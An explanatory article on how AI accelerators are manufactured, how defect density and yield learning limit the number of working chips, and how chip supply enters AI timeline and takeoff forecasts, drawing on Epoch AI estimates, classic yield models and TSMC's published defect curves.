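# Chip yield learning and manufacturing limits in AI timeline models

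## How an AI chip is made and why forecasters count chips

An AI accelerator is a packaged processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Developers have made AI models more capable partly by using more computing power, so many forecasts of AI progress begin with an estimate of the computing power developers will have in a given year. That amount depends on how many silicon wafers the chip factories can process, what share of the resulting chips work, and how fast suppliers can provide the memory and packaging each chip needs.

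Manufacturing matters most when buyers want more chips than factories can make, as they do in late 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the processors in most leading accelerators. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding but customers kept raising their requests, Zheng (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

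### From blank wafer to shipped accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. In a chip fabrication plant, or fab, machines build a grid of identical circuits on the wafer. Each circuit is a die, which becomes a chip once a saw has cut it from the wafer. According to *Understanding Lead Times*, a buyers' guide from the Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA), wafers travel in lots of up to 25 through a repeating sequence of lithography (projecting a pattern onto the surface through a mask), etching, ion implantation and deposition of new material. Each pass makes one mask layer. An older 28-nanometre chip needs 40 to 50 layers, and a 5-nanometre chip could need 100. In total, a wafer may go through as many as 1,400 process steps, according to Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021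 article for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body.

A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are N7, N5, N3 and N2. A lower number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the supply of AI hardware, found that the leading accelerators of 2024 and 2025 from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all used dies made on N5-family or N3-family nodes.

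The time a lot spends in the fab is its cycle time. Yinug put it at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. ECIA's rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days per layer gives a similar range, since 100 layers would take 100 to 150 days, or roughly 14 to 21 weeks. The agreement is partly coincidence, because ECIA's 100-layer figure assumes a fab without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a newer technique that needs fewer passes, and neither source measured accelerators in particular. Cycle time tends to fall as a process matures and rises when a fab is full, because lots then wait longer between machines.

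Once a wafer is complete, technicians test its dies and cut them apart, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks. Some finished wafers go into storage instead, in a "die bank" from which a manufacturer can later fill orders without waiting for the fab.

To become an accelerator, a working die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other companies make as stacks of memory dies, and very dense connections to that memory. For most accelerators, TSMC provides these connections through CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on a shared connecting layer, the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that links it to the circuit board. TSMC also does this on 300-millimetre wafers, with several packages per wafer, so "wafers per month" can refer to packaging as well as fabrication. CoWoS, final assembly and final test together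 take about eight weeks. The HBM must be on hand before they begin, and if the packaging fails, the good dies and memory already in the package are scrapped too.

| Stage | Typical duration | Position relative to shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 14–20 weeks | Starts 24–30 weeks before, ends about 10 weeks before |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | Starts about 10 weeks before |
| CoWoS with HBM, assembly, final test | About 8 weeks | Starts about 8 weeks before |

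Epoch AI has published two different lags for the compute die. The 10 weeks in the table, from its detailed methodology, is the time from completed wafer to shipped accelerator, with a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks. Epoch AI starts from the completed wafer because it infers wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC books on wafers it has finished and shipped. A shorter Epoch AI analysis of 2025 supply placed the fabrication of the die "roughly 16 weeks before shipment", without specifying whether that meant the start or the end of fabrication. The two figures are compatible if the 16 weeks are counted from a point partway through fabrication. A wafer that spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab and leaves 10 weeks before shipment is still being processed 16 weeks before shipment. The 10-week lag is safer to use because its starting point is explicit.

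With fabrication added to that lag, an accelerator ships about half a year after its wafer enters production. Apart from what manufacturers can draw from die banks, the accelerators that will ship over the next few months are already in production, and starting more wafers today increases shipments two quarters later. This delay matters little for a forecast about 2030 but more for interpreting quarterly data, so Epoch AI assigns about 77% of the wafers used for a quarter's shipments to the previous quarter.

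### More wafers, more working chips, more power per chip

Epoch AI converts accelerators into wafers with a short formula. Turned around, it gives the number of accelerators that a supply of wafers can support:

accelerators = wafers × (dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator) × die yield × packaging yield

Yield is the share of manufactured units that work well enough to sell. Die yield measures this for the dies on a wafer, and packaging yield measures it for finished packages. Forecasters multiply the number of working accelerators by the computing power of each to estimate the total computing power produced. That total can grow because manufacturers process more wafers, raise yield, or make each accelerator more powerful, and these three sources of growth behave differently.

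A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it can begin processing in a month. Utilisation is the share of that capacity in use, and fabs seldom have much to spare. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) recorded average utilisation above 95% during the chip shortage of 2021. The industry regards anything over 80% as full in the long run. When fabs are full, more wafers have to come from new fabs or from better use of existing ones, and TSMC is trying both. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described three additional N3 fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, along with the conversion of N5 tools to N3, productivity gains that draw more wafers from existing plants, and flexible use of capacity across N7, N5 and N3. Converting tools is quicker than building fabs,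 but it adds N3 capacity by reducing N5 capacity, and AI accelerators use both.

A higher yield produces more accelerators from the same wafers. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50 to 85% for dies at advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end. A hypothetical fab line might complete 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each wafer and two dies in each accelerator. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, the line supports about 200,000 accelerators a month. Raising die yield to 80% increases that to 228,000, and a perfect die yield would give 285,000. Manufacturers raise yields as they gain time and volume on a process, which the industry calls yield learning. A rise from the bottom of Epoch AI's range to the top would increase output by 70%. But die yield cannot exceed 100%, so a given process can make that gain only once, whereas wafer capacity has no such ceiling.

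Performance per chip can grow while the number of chips stands still. To compare fleets of unlike chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a GPU that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's estimates for the first quarter of 2024 give a sense of how much the conversion changes the picture:

| Accelerator | Chips shipped | H100e | H100e per chip |
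|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 551,000 | 551,000 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v5e | 416,000 | 83,000 | 0.20 |
| Nvidia H20 | 139,000 | 21,000 | 0.15 |
| AMD MI300X | 34,000 | 46,000 | 1.32 |

Google's TPU v5e outnumbered AMD's MI300X by twelve to one in that quarter, yet supplied less than twice the computing power. The unit reflects arithmetic speed but not memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80.

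The number of chips and the computing power of each usually rise together. Epoch AI estimated that in the third quarter of 2026, shipments of TPUs by Broadcom, which makes them with Google, grew by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e. The average chip was therefore about a fifth more powerful. More powerful chips also take more manufacturing, because they often contain more silicon and nearly always more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than three times as much as the original H100.

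The formula above gives only an upper limit, partly because an accelerator needs compute dies, HBM and a CoWoS package, and whichever is scarcest sets total output. Economists call that input the binding constraint. If packaging or memory is short, a better die yield leaves more good dies in storage but does not increase the month's accelerator shipments. It still lowers the cost of each die and frees some wafers for other products.

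### Where chips enter the forecasts

A timeline model is a quantitative model of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves afterwards, once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Its main output is often a length of time, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, defines as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Some models estimate both.

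Most forecasters work with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, with considerable uncertainty about each factor.

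The simplest procedure in a timeline model is to estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires, project effective compute forward, and find the date when the two meet. Chips enter through the physical part of the projection. In a breakdown like that of Genewein and colleagues, the number of chips is only implicit in the money spent and in what a dollar buys, and wafers, yield, packaging and memory do not appear. This shortcut is fair as long as more money brings more chips within the year. When the fabs are full, some of the extra money goes into higher prices or into deposits on capacity that will open later, and spending becomes a poor guide to the number of chips.

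Takeoff models account for chips for a different reason. AI systems that do research have to run on accelerators, and so do the experiments they design. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a combined timeline and takeoff model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, further gains in automated coding matter less and less once a project runs short of computing power for experiments. In some of its simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after compute grows further.

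The speed of an AI takeoff determines which fabs can supply its chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pacing of AI development, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that, at full speed, it would take about a year and a half to get from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is enough time for about three rounds of production from blank wafer to shipped accelerator, but the Semiconductor Industry Association put the average construction time of a new fab at 18 to 24 months. A takeoff that fast would therefore run almost entirely on chips from fabs that were standing or under construction when it began. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adopts the same 18 months, and its assumption that installed compute keeps growing throughout, whatever a lab chooses to do, depends on those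 fabs.

The world's stock of installed AI compute passed 15 million H100e in data that Epoch AI published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and it had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Additions to the stock are a better guide to manufacturing than its total size. They grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 arrived, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's more recent estimate. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate, so a model that projects continued 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock assumes that growth in additions will speed up again.

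The AI Futures Project names limits on chip production among the things that could bend its trend downwards, and it leaves the automation of hardware production out of its model. This raises the general question of whether a smooth curve for compute is good enough or the models need to include chip factories, and the narrower question of whether yield learning is the missing part. Yield learning may matter less because yield has a ceiling and good dies are useless without memory and packaging. But it may matter more because yield is usually worst just after a new process or product enters production, when the most powerful chips are scarcest.

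## How defects determine the number of working chips

A die fails when a defect lands where it breaks the circuit. The defect might be a particle that shorts two wires, a pinhole in an insulating layer or a scratch. A large die is more likely to have a defect than a small one, so two products from the same fab line can have very different yields.

To compare yields fairly, engineers measure the cleanliness of the process separately from die size, using defect density (D0), the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. D0 excludes most particles because they do not kill chips. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) explains that small defects seldom bridge two wires and very large ones are rare, so defects about the size of the chip's finest features cause most of the damage. At a D0 of 0.1, a 300-millimetre wafer has about 71 fatal defects. If 1,400 process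 steps contributed equally, each would add an average of about one fatal defect per 20 wafers.

### Four yield formulas

The simplest yield formula assumes that defects occur independently and that a single defect ruins a die. If the defect density is D0, a die of area A has A·D0 defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it has none as Y = e^(−A·D0). In this model the defect densities of separate process steps add up, so a fab can calculate how much yield it would gain by making one step cleaner.

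The formula underestimates yield for large dies because real defects cluster. Suppose half of all wafers are perfect and the other half have 0.2 defects per cm², so the average is 0.1. An 8.14 cm² die, the size of an H100, would yield 100% on the perfect wafers and 20% on the others, or 60% overall. If the same defects were spread evenly across all wafers, the yield would be 44%. Clustering raises yield because more defects land on dies that other defects have already ruined. A 1 cm² die rarely has two defects, so clustering raises its yield only from 90% to 91%.

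Murphy (1964), in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, let defect density vary from chip to chip and averaged the Poisson yield over that variation. Later formulas use the same method but assume different distributions. Murphy's best-known formula assumes a triangular distribution, which Stapper (1991), in *On Murphy's yield integral*, described as an unnecessary stand-in for a bell curve. In 1967, R. B. Seeds proposed an exponential distribution, in which most areas have few defects and a few have many. According to Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, Okabe, Nagata and Shimada in 1972 and Stapper in 1973 used the more flexible gamma distribution, which leads to the negative binomial model.

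| Model | Assumed variation in defect density | Die yield |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | None | e^(−A·D0) |
| Murphy | Triangular, from 0 to 2·D0 | ((1 − e^(−A·D0)) ÷ (A·D0))² |
| Seeds | Exponential | 1 ÷ (1 + A·D0) |
| Negative binomial | Gamma, with cluster parameter α | (1 + A·D0 ÷ α)^(−α) |

In the negative binomial model, a low α means that defects are strongly clustered. According to Leachman's Berkeley course notes, *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014), the model becomes the Seeds formula at α = 1, is close to Murphy's formula at 5, and is practically Poisson from about 10. Semiconductor Digest reported that the US industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted the negative binomial. Its weakness is that it requires a value for α. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of 0.3 to 7, and MIT OpenCourseWare gives 1.5 to 2 for memory chips and microprocessors. Engineers without their own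 defect data often use Murphy's formula instead.

The standard negative binomial model also assumes that clusters of defects are larger than chips, which may not hold for accelerators. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that chips of around a square inch (6.5 cm²) may be larger than the clusters, and an H100 die is bigger than that. If a die spans several independent patches of wafer, their defect densities average out, which brings its yield closer to the Poisson figure.

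### Why large dies gain most from cleaner processing

TSMC has published a few defect densities. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² for N5 in August 2020, when it had just entered volume production, and 0.09 for N7 three quarters into its volume production. The H100 uses a version of N5, so 0.1 is a reasonable example value, though not a measurement of the H100. The table compares the H100 die with a 1 cm² phone chip and shows the effect of halving D0 to 0.05.

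| Model | 1 cm² die | 8.14 cm² die | Extra good large dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 90% → 95% | 44% → 67% | 50% |
| Murphy | 91% → 95% | 47% → 67% | 44% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 91% → 95% | 51% → 69% | 37% |
| Seeds | 91% → 95% | 55% → 71% | 29% |

A 300-millimetre wafer holds 72 full dies of the H100's size. Under the Poisson model, halving the defect density D0 raises the number of working dies by half, from 32 to 48, but raises the phone chip's output by only 5%. Yield learning, which lowers D0 as a process matures, therefore benefits an accelerator maker far more than a phone chip maker.

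The predicted gain from reducing defects depends on the yield formula, and the formulas differ most when a process is new and its defect density is high. At a D0 of 0.3, the large die yields 9% under Poisson, 14% under Murphy and 29% under Seeds. Reducing D0 from 0.3 to 0.1 would then multiply the output of good dies by five under Poisson but by less than two under Seeds. A forecaster who applies the Poisson formula to a new accelerator will overestimate both the early shortage and the recovery.

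The choice of formula also affects published defect densities (D0), because fabs often infer them from yield. If half of a batch of H100-sized dies work, the Poisson formula gives a D0 of 0.085 defects per cm² and the Seeds formula gives 0.123.

### Selling dies with faulty parts switched off

All four formulas treat a die with one fatal defect as scrap. Accelerator designers avoid much of this loss by putting more processor blocks on each die than the product will use and switching off the bad ones. According to Nvidia's white paper on the H100, the full die has 144 of these blocks, and the fastest version uses 132 of them, along with 50 of the 60 megabytes of cache and 10 of the 12 memory controllers. AMD describes the two idle units on each compute die of its MI300X as "disabled for yield management". Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* gives the equivalent figures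 for the newer AMD MI355X and Nvidia B200.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | Blocks per die | In use | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 144 | 132 | 8% |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 40 | 38 | 5% |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 80 | 74 | 8% |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 36 | 32 | 11% |

Spare blocks help only if the defect lands in a block. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) says that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring may take up as much as half of a large processor. If half of the H100 die were blocks and a defect anywhere else were fatal, the Poisson yield at a D0 of 0.1 would rise from 44% to 67%, the same gain as from halving the defect density. Each die would have 8% fewer active blocks than a perfect one, but a wafer would still supply about 38% more working blocks than if every defect were fatal. The benefit is probably larger, since the unused cache and memory controllers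 suggest that Nvidia can tolerate some defects there too. But a dense cluster of defects can exhaust the spares.

Yield learning adds fewer good dies when a chip has spares. In the same example, halving D0 raises the yield from 67% to 82%, which gives 23% more good dies, compared with 50% more for a die without spares. Accelerators still gain more than phone chips do, but formulas that ignore spares overstate the difference.

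Cerebras takes the idea furthest, with a processor that fills most of a wafer. At a D0 of 0.1, a chip that size would have about 46 fatal defects, and the Poisson model puts the chance of having none at less than one in a billion billion. Cerebras can still sell the processor because it has 970,000 tiny cores, of which 900,000 are active, and wiring that can route around the defective ones. Cerebras estimates that a defect disables about 0.05 mm² of its chip and about 6 mm² of an H100. The company has an interest in the comparison, and it overstates the size of the H100's processor blocks by treating the whole die as if they filled it. Still, its processor shows that area alone does not determine yield.

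A die with too many faults for the best product can go into a cheaper one. Nvidia also sells an H100 with 114 active blocks, made from the same die design. Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, proposed leaving some faulty arithmetic units running. In their simulations, networks lost less than 1% of their accuracy when 5% of the units were faulty. They tested mainly small image-recognition networks, so the result may not apply to today's large language models. They also noted that switching off single units is harder in designs such as Google's TPU, where the units work in lockstep.

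### Splitting a large design into smaller dies

Designers can also build an accelerator from several smaller dies, often called chiplets, and join them in the package. Under the Poisson model, an 8.14 cm² design cut into eight equal dies would yield about 90% per die at a D0 of 0.1. The gain depends on testing the dies before assembly, so that one defect wastes only an eighth of the silicon. If a manufacturer joined eight untested dies at random, all eight would work only 44% of the time, the same as for the single large die.

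AMD builds the MI300X from eight compute dies and uses six of the same dies in a smaller processor. Multi-die designs need extra silicon to connect the dies, and they move some of the risk into packaging, which can also fail.

Designers split chips to get around the size limit on a single die, as well as to improve yield. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* cites 858 mm² as the largest die that standard lithography equipment can print, and the H100's die is almost that large. Joining two dies of nearly that size produces a more powerful accelerator, but each die is as exposed to defects as the H100's.

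### Losses from other causes

Some dies fail even though no stray particle has hit them. For example, thin films are hard to control near the edge of a wafer, so the outermost dies often fail together. Engineers call these patterned losses systematic and usually account for them by multiplying the random-defect yield by a separate factor. Sadi and Guin note that chiplets, which are smaller dies, reduce losses from random particles but remain vulnerable to flaws in the printed pattern.

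Systematic losses can be large. In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five chip companies and separated the systematic and random yield losses of eleven products. Systematic losses were larger in eight. One product, with a die of only 0.29 cm², had an overall yield of 36%. Systematic problems alone would have limited it to 55%, and random defects alone to 66%. The survey shows that a low yield does not necessarily mean a process is contaminated, but its proportions may not hold for N5 or N3, because it covered processes from 350 to 130 nanometres and counted temporary bursts of contamination as systematic.

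A die that passes every functional test can still run too slowly or draw too much power to be sold at its intended grade. Small deviations in line width and material properties can cause this. Parametric yield is the share of dies that meet such speed and power specifications. It depends partly on a commercial decision, since a designer can accept more dies by lowering the advertised speed, raising the power limit or switching off more blocks. For example, the H100 version with 114 active blocks runs within 350 watts and, by Nvidia's figures, delivers 65% of the fastest version's performance on half the power.

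### What outsiders know about accelerator yields

Manufacturers do not disclose the yields of particular accelerators. Sadi and Guin call yield data "a well-guarded trade secret", though bad yields sometimes become obvious when they delay a product. TSMC occasionally publishes defect densities, but these are for a whole manufacturing process. Calculating the yield of an H100 from them would also require knowing how the defects cluster, which faults the design tolerates and how strict Nvidia's speed and power limits are.

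Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85% for dies at advanced nodes. Its model gives each chip's yield a low, a middle and a high value and samples across them. In the worked example, an H100-sized die without spares has a yield of 44%, slightly below Epoch AI's range, while one with half of its area protected has a yield of 67%, which is within it.

Before packaging losses, a million H100s would take about 16,000 wafers at a yield of 85% and about 28,000 at 50%. Epoch AI estimates chip numbers largely from sales and works back to wafers, so a wrong yield distorts its estimate of how much fab capacity AI uses, but not its estimate of the number of chips. In a forecast that starts from wafer capacity and works forward, any error in the yield directly changes the estimated number of accelerators.

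## How yield improves after a new process enters production

A forecaster looking several years ahead also has to estimate how yield will change, because defect density falls as a fab gains experience with a process. According to Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a memory chip's production, but with enough experience the share can drop below 10%. Much of the improvement comes during the ramp, which Terwiesch and Xu (2004) define as the period after a new process enters a production facility, when the manufacturer scales up from small laboratory batches to the volumes customers want. For AI, the effect depends on how fast yields rise and on whether accelerators are among the first products made on a new process or come later, when yields have already improved.

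### How engineers find and remove defects

Engineers raise yield by repeating a loop. They run wafers, inspect and test them, trace failures to a machine, a material or a design feature, change the process, and run more wafers to check the change. If a wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, engineers can complete about three loops a year. In practice, they overlap many experiments, inspect wafers partway through, and run short test sequences that cover only a few layers. But some faults appear only when the finished circuit is tested, so the cycle time limits how quickly engineers can fix them.

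*SLIM* (Leachman, Kang and Lin, 2002) describes how Samsung cut the fabrication cycle time for its memory chips from more than 80 days to less than 30, largely through better scheduling. This raised the number of complete loops possible in a year from four or five to twelve.

Volume matters because small sources of defects are hard to detect. Suppose a process has a D0 of 0.1, or about 71 fatal defects per wafer, and engineers compare wafers made with and without a proposed fix. If the fix removes 5% of the defects, they need about 45 wafers in each group to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. If it removes 1%, they need more than 1,100. These figures assume that defects are independent and that engineers can count every one, so a real fab would need more. Engineers therefore tend to fix the largest problems first, with few wafers, and need more wafers to confirm each later gain.

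Making a variety of products also helps improve yield. A process may print one arrangement of wires reliably and fail on another, so a new design can expose a weakness that earlier designs did not reveal. In April 2025 TSMC named production volume and product diversity as the main drivers of falling defect density, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Customers had submitted four times as many finished designs for TSMC's N2 process as they had for N3 at the same stage, according to Wang (2026), *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*.

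Experiments use wafers that the fab could otherwise sell. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, modelled this trade-off. Prices are highest during the ramp, which makes each experimental wafer expensive, but an early discovery improves every wafer that follows. For example, a fab that gives 5% of its wafers to experiments for two quarters loses a tenth of a quarter's output. If its yield then rises from 60% to 66%, it recovers the loss in one quarter. When capacity is short, the manufacturer cannot replace bad dies by starting more wafers, and *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* finds that yield is especially important in such periods. In Terwiesch and Bohn's model, however, faster production causes more defects.

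### Does yield improve with time or with volume?

There are two common ways to describe the fall in defects mathematically. In the first, defect density decays exponentially with time towards a floor:

D(t) = D_floor + (D_start − D_floor) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the start of production and τ sets the speed of improvement. In the second, defect density follows a power law in cumulative output:

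D(n) = D_first × n^(−b)

Here n is the fab's total output on the process so far, divided by its output in the first quarter, and D_first is the defect density at the end of that quarter. Each doubling of n multiplies defect density by 2^(−b), which is a 20% reduction when b = 0.32.

Both formulas in the table start at a D0 of 0.30 and leave out the floor. Defects fall by 20% a quarter in the time-based version and by 20% per doubling in the volume-based version.

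| End of quarter | Falls with time | Falls with volume, steady output | Falls with volume, cumulative output doubling every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The second and fourth columns are identical because a power law in cumulative output is also an exponential in time when cumulative output grows exponentially. A forecaster therefore cannot tell the two formulas apart using data from a steep ramp. They diverge once output levels off, because each further doubling of cumulative output then takes twice as long as the last. After two years of steady output, an H100-sized die would yield about 60% under the time-based formula and 29% under the volume-based one, using the Poisson model. A surge of orders would raise yields sooner if volume drives learning, but would not change the rate of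 improvement if time does.

Separating the effects of time and volume requires data in which the two diverge, such as data from several companies making the same product at different rates. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering successive generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. They found that production costs fell on average by about 20% with each doubling of experience.

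They then added a time trend to check whether costs were simply falling over time. The average learning rate fell only to 18%, which favours volume as the explanation, but the rate changed much more in some generations. It fell from 18% to 1% for 1-megabit chips and from 16% to 7% for 16-megabit chips, and rose from 19% to 32% for 4-megabit chips. When time and volume increase together this closely, the improvement can be attributed to either one in a regression. An earlier study by Harald Gruber, which they cite, found no significant learning in DRAM after controlling for time and current output.

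The 20% figure describes costs, not defects. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data from the companies, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of competition and an assumed sensitivity of demand to price. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found weaker learning after allowing for companies that sell several generations at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life.

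Yield also cannot keep pace for long with a cost curve that falls 20% with each doubling of output. If a die starts at a 50% yield and all the savings come from yield, three doublings bring the yield to 98%, and a fourth would bring it to an impossible 122%. Further savings have to come from other sources, such as cheaper wafers or smaller dies. A forecaster who applies the memory-chip learning rate to accelerator output year after year will soon project more working chips than the wafers contain.

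### Learning as something companies pay for

Both formulas treat learning as automatic. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) concludes that learning mostly results from deliberate work. Hatch and Mowery had better data for studying this because a Berkeley benchmarking project, in which Leachman took part, had collected defect densities from fabs around the world.

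*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) reports that yield improved with production volume, but improved faster in fabs that assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. Fabs had a limited number of these engineers, so when a new process was introduced, engineers moved over to fix it and learning on the older processes slowed. A company that ramps several processes in one place may therefore make slower progress on the older ones while it improves the newest.

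Fabs also started with widely different defect densities, and those that started high found it very hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. In a comparison of eight processes for 4-megabit DRAM, Appleyard and colleagues estimated what poor yields cost each producer, assuming that every wafer cost $1,000. A chip cost about $15 to make before yield losses. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per chip than the best of the eight. The differences narrowed but had not disappeared after three years.

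Even so, launching late usually cost these companies more than launching with a low yield, because memory prices fell so quickly. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to begin selling before they have fixed a process. A low yield at launch may reflect a decision to launch early, as well as the difficulty of the technology.

These results come from the 1990s, and the management practices that mattered in the wider sample explained much less among makers of custom chips, a group that included foundries. TSMC is a foundry, although its current processes are far more complex than any in the sample. The direction of the findings probably still holds, but the exact learning rates may be different today.

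### What carries over to a new node or a new fab

The evidence is mixed on whether experience with one chip generation helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM lowered the cost of the next by a meaningful amount in only two of seven cases. Companies also learned from competitors' production, at about a third of the rate they learned from their own, and it made no difference whether the competitor was in the same country. Because competitors together made far more chips than any one company, most of a company's useful experience came from them.

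For logic chips, the carry-over depends partly on how much of the old process the new one keeps. N3 reuses 85 to 90% of the tools that TSMC uses for N5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Reusing tools helps, but new steps can still interact with old ones in unexpected ways. A manager in the Berkeley project told Appleyard and colleagues that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve", where a module is a group of related process steps.

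Moving an existing process to another fab is easier, although some knowledge doesn't transfer. Hatch and Mowery found that companies did better when they developed new processes in a dedicated facility near the production fab, with the same equipment in both. Intel went further with its Copy Exactly policy, under which the receiving fab reproduces the original fab's machines and settings and delays its own improvements until production is running.

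Results from TSMC's recent fabs suggest that a mature process can move to a new site with little loss of yield. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that the early yield at the company's first Arizona fab was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The Arizona fab makes N4, a refinement of N5, which TSMC had already been producing for years. The result is weak evidence of how well a new process would yield at a new site.

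N2 is a harder case. TSMC planned to start N2 production at five fab phases (sections of a site) within the first year. It told customers that transferring the technology between teams took 20% less time than for N3, but didn't disclose how long either transfer took. Tom's Hardware suggested that the parallel ramp might speed up learning, because each phase produces its own defect data and standard recipes let engineers copy a fix from one phase to the others. This is plausible, and capacity and yield would then grow together. But five phases also need five sets of engineers, and the Berkeley results suggest that engineers can be the scarcer input.

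### TSMC's defect curves

The best public evidence on recent nodes comes from the charts TSMC shows at its technology symposiums. The April 2025 chart compared defects on N7, N5, N3 and N2 from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. As Tom's Hardware described it, defects fell steeply on all four nodes, with N5 improving fastest early on and N7 most gradually. N2 started with more defects than N5, but its defects then fell sharply, much as N3's had. According to TSMC, N2 had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than any of the other three nodes had at the same stage.

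N2 was an unusual test because it introduced a new kind of transistor, the gate-all-around nanosheet, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The three earlier nodes all used FinFETs, an older design, so an early curve as good as theirs was an achievement. But N2 was still two quarters from mass production, so the chart could show only about one quarter's worth of N2 data.

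According to SemiWiki, Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, later said that N2 had entered volume production with an improved yield learning curve despite its greater complexity. By mid-2026 TSMC was describing N2's curve as better than N3's, which is an easier comparison than N5 because N3 had a difficult start.

The 2025 comparison shows the nodes' relative positions but doesn't give the defects per square centimetre that an outsider would need to calculate yield. The clearest figures are still from 2020, and they put both N7 and N5 at about 0.1. N5 had reached that level at an earlier stage, and TSMC expected it to drop below 0.10 within a quarter. Cutress attributed part of N5's lead to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, because one EUV step could replace four older ones, leaving fewer chances for something to go wrong.

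The curves also leave out some parametric losses. The horizontal axis shows time rather than wafers, so the chart cannot show whether time or volume drives learning. The chart also groups variants of a node, such as N3 and the later N3P, which blurs the difference between a troubled first version and its replacement. Finally, TSMC decides when mass production begins, so if it waits for a process to improve before declaring the start, that process will look better "at the same stage" than one it rushed.

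### When a ramp goes badly

A chipmaker sometimes raises yield by changing a process instead of perfecting it, as TSMC did with N3. The first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Most customers adopted N3E, a relaxed version with far fewer EUV layers. A smooth learning curve for "N3" would miss this switch between versions.

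Intel's 10-nanometre process went much worse, despite the company's long experience and ample money. In 2015 Intel postponed its first 10-nanometre products to 2017, and in April 2018 it moved volume production to 2019, saying that yields were improving more slowly than it had expected. The company had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area in a single generation. It was also working without EUV, so it had to build up the finest patterns in several passes.

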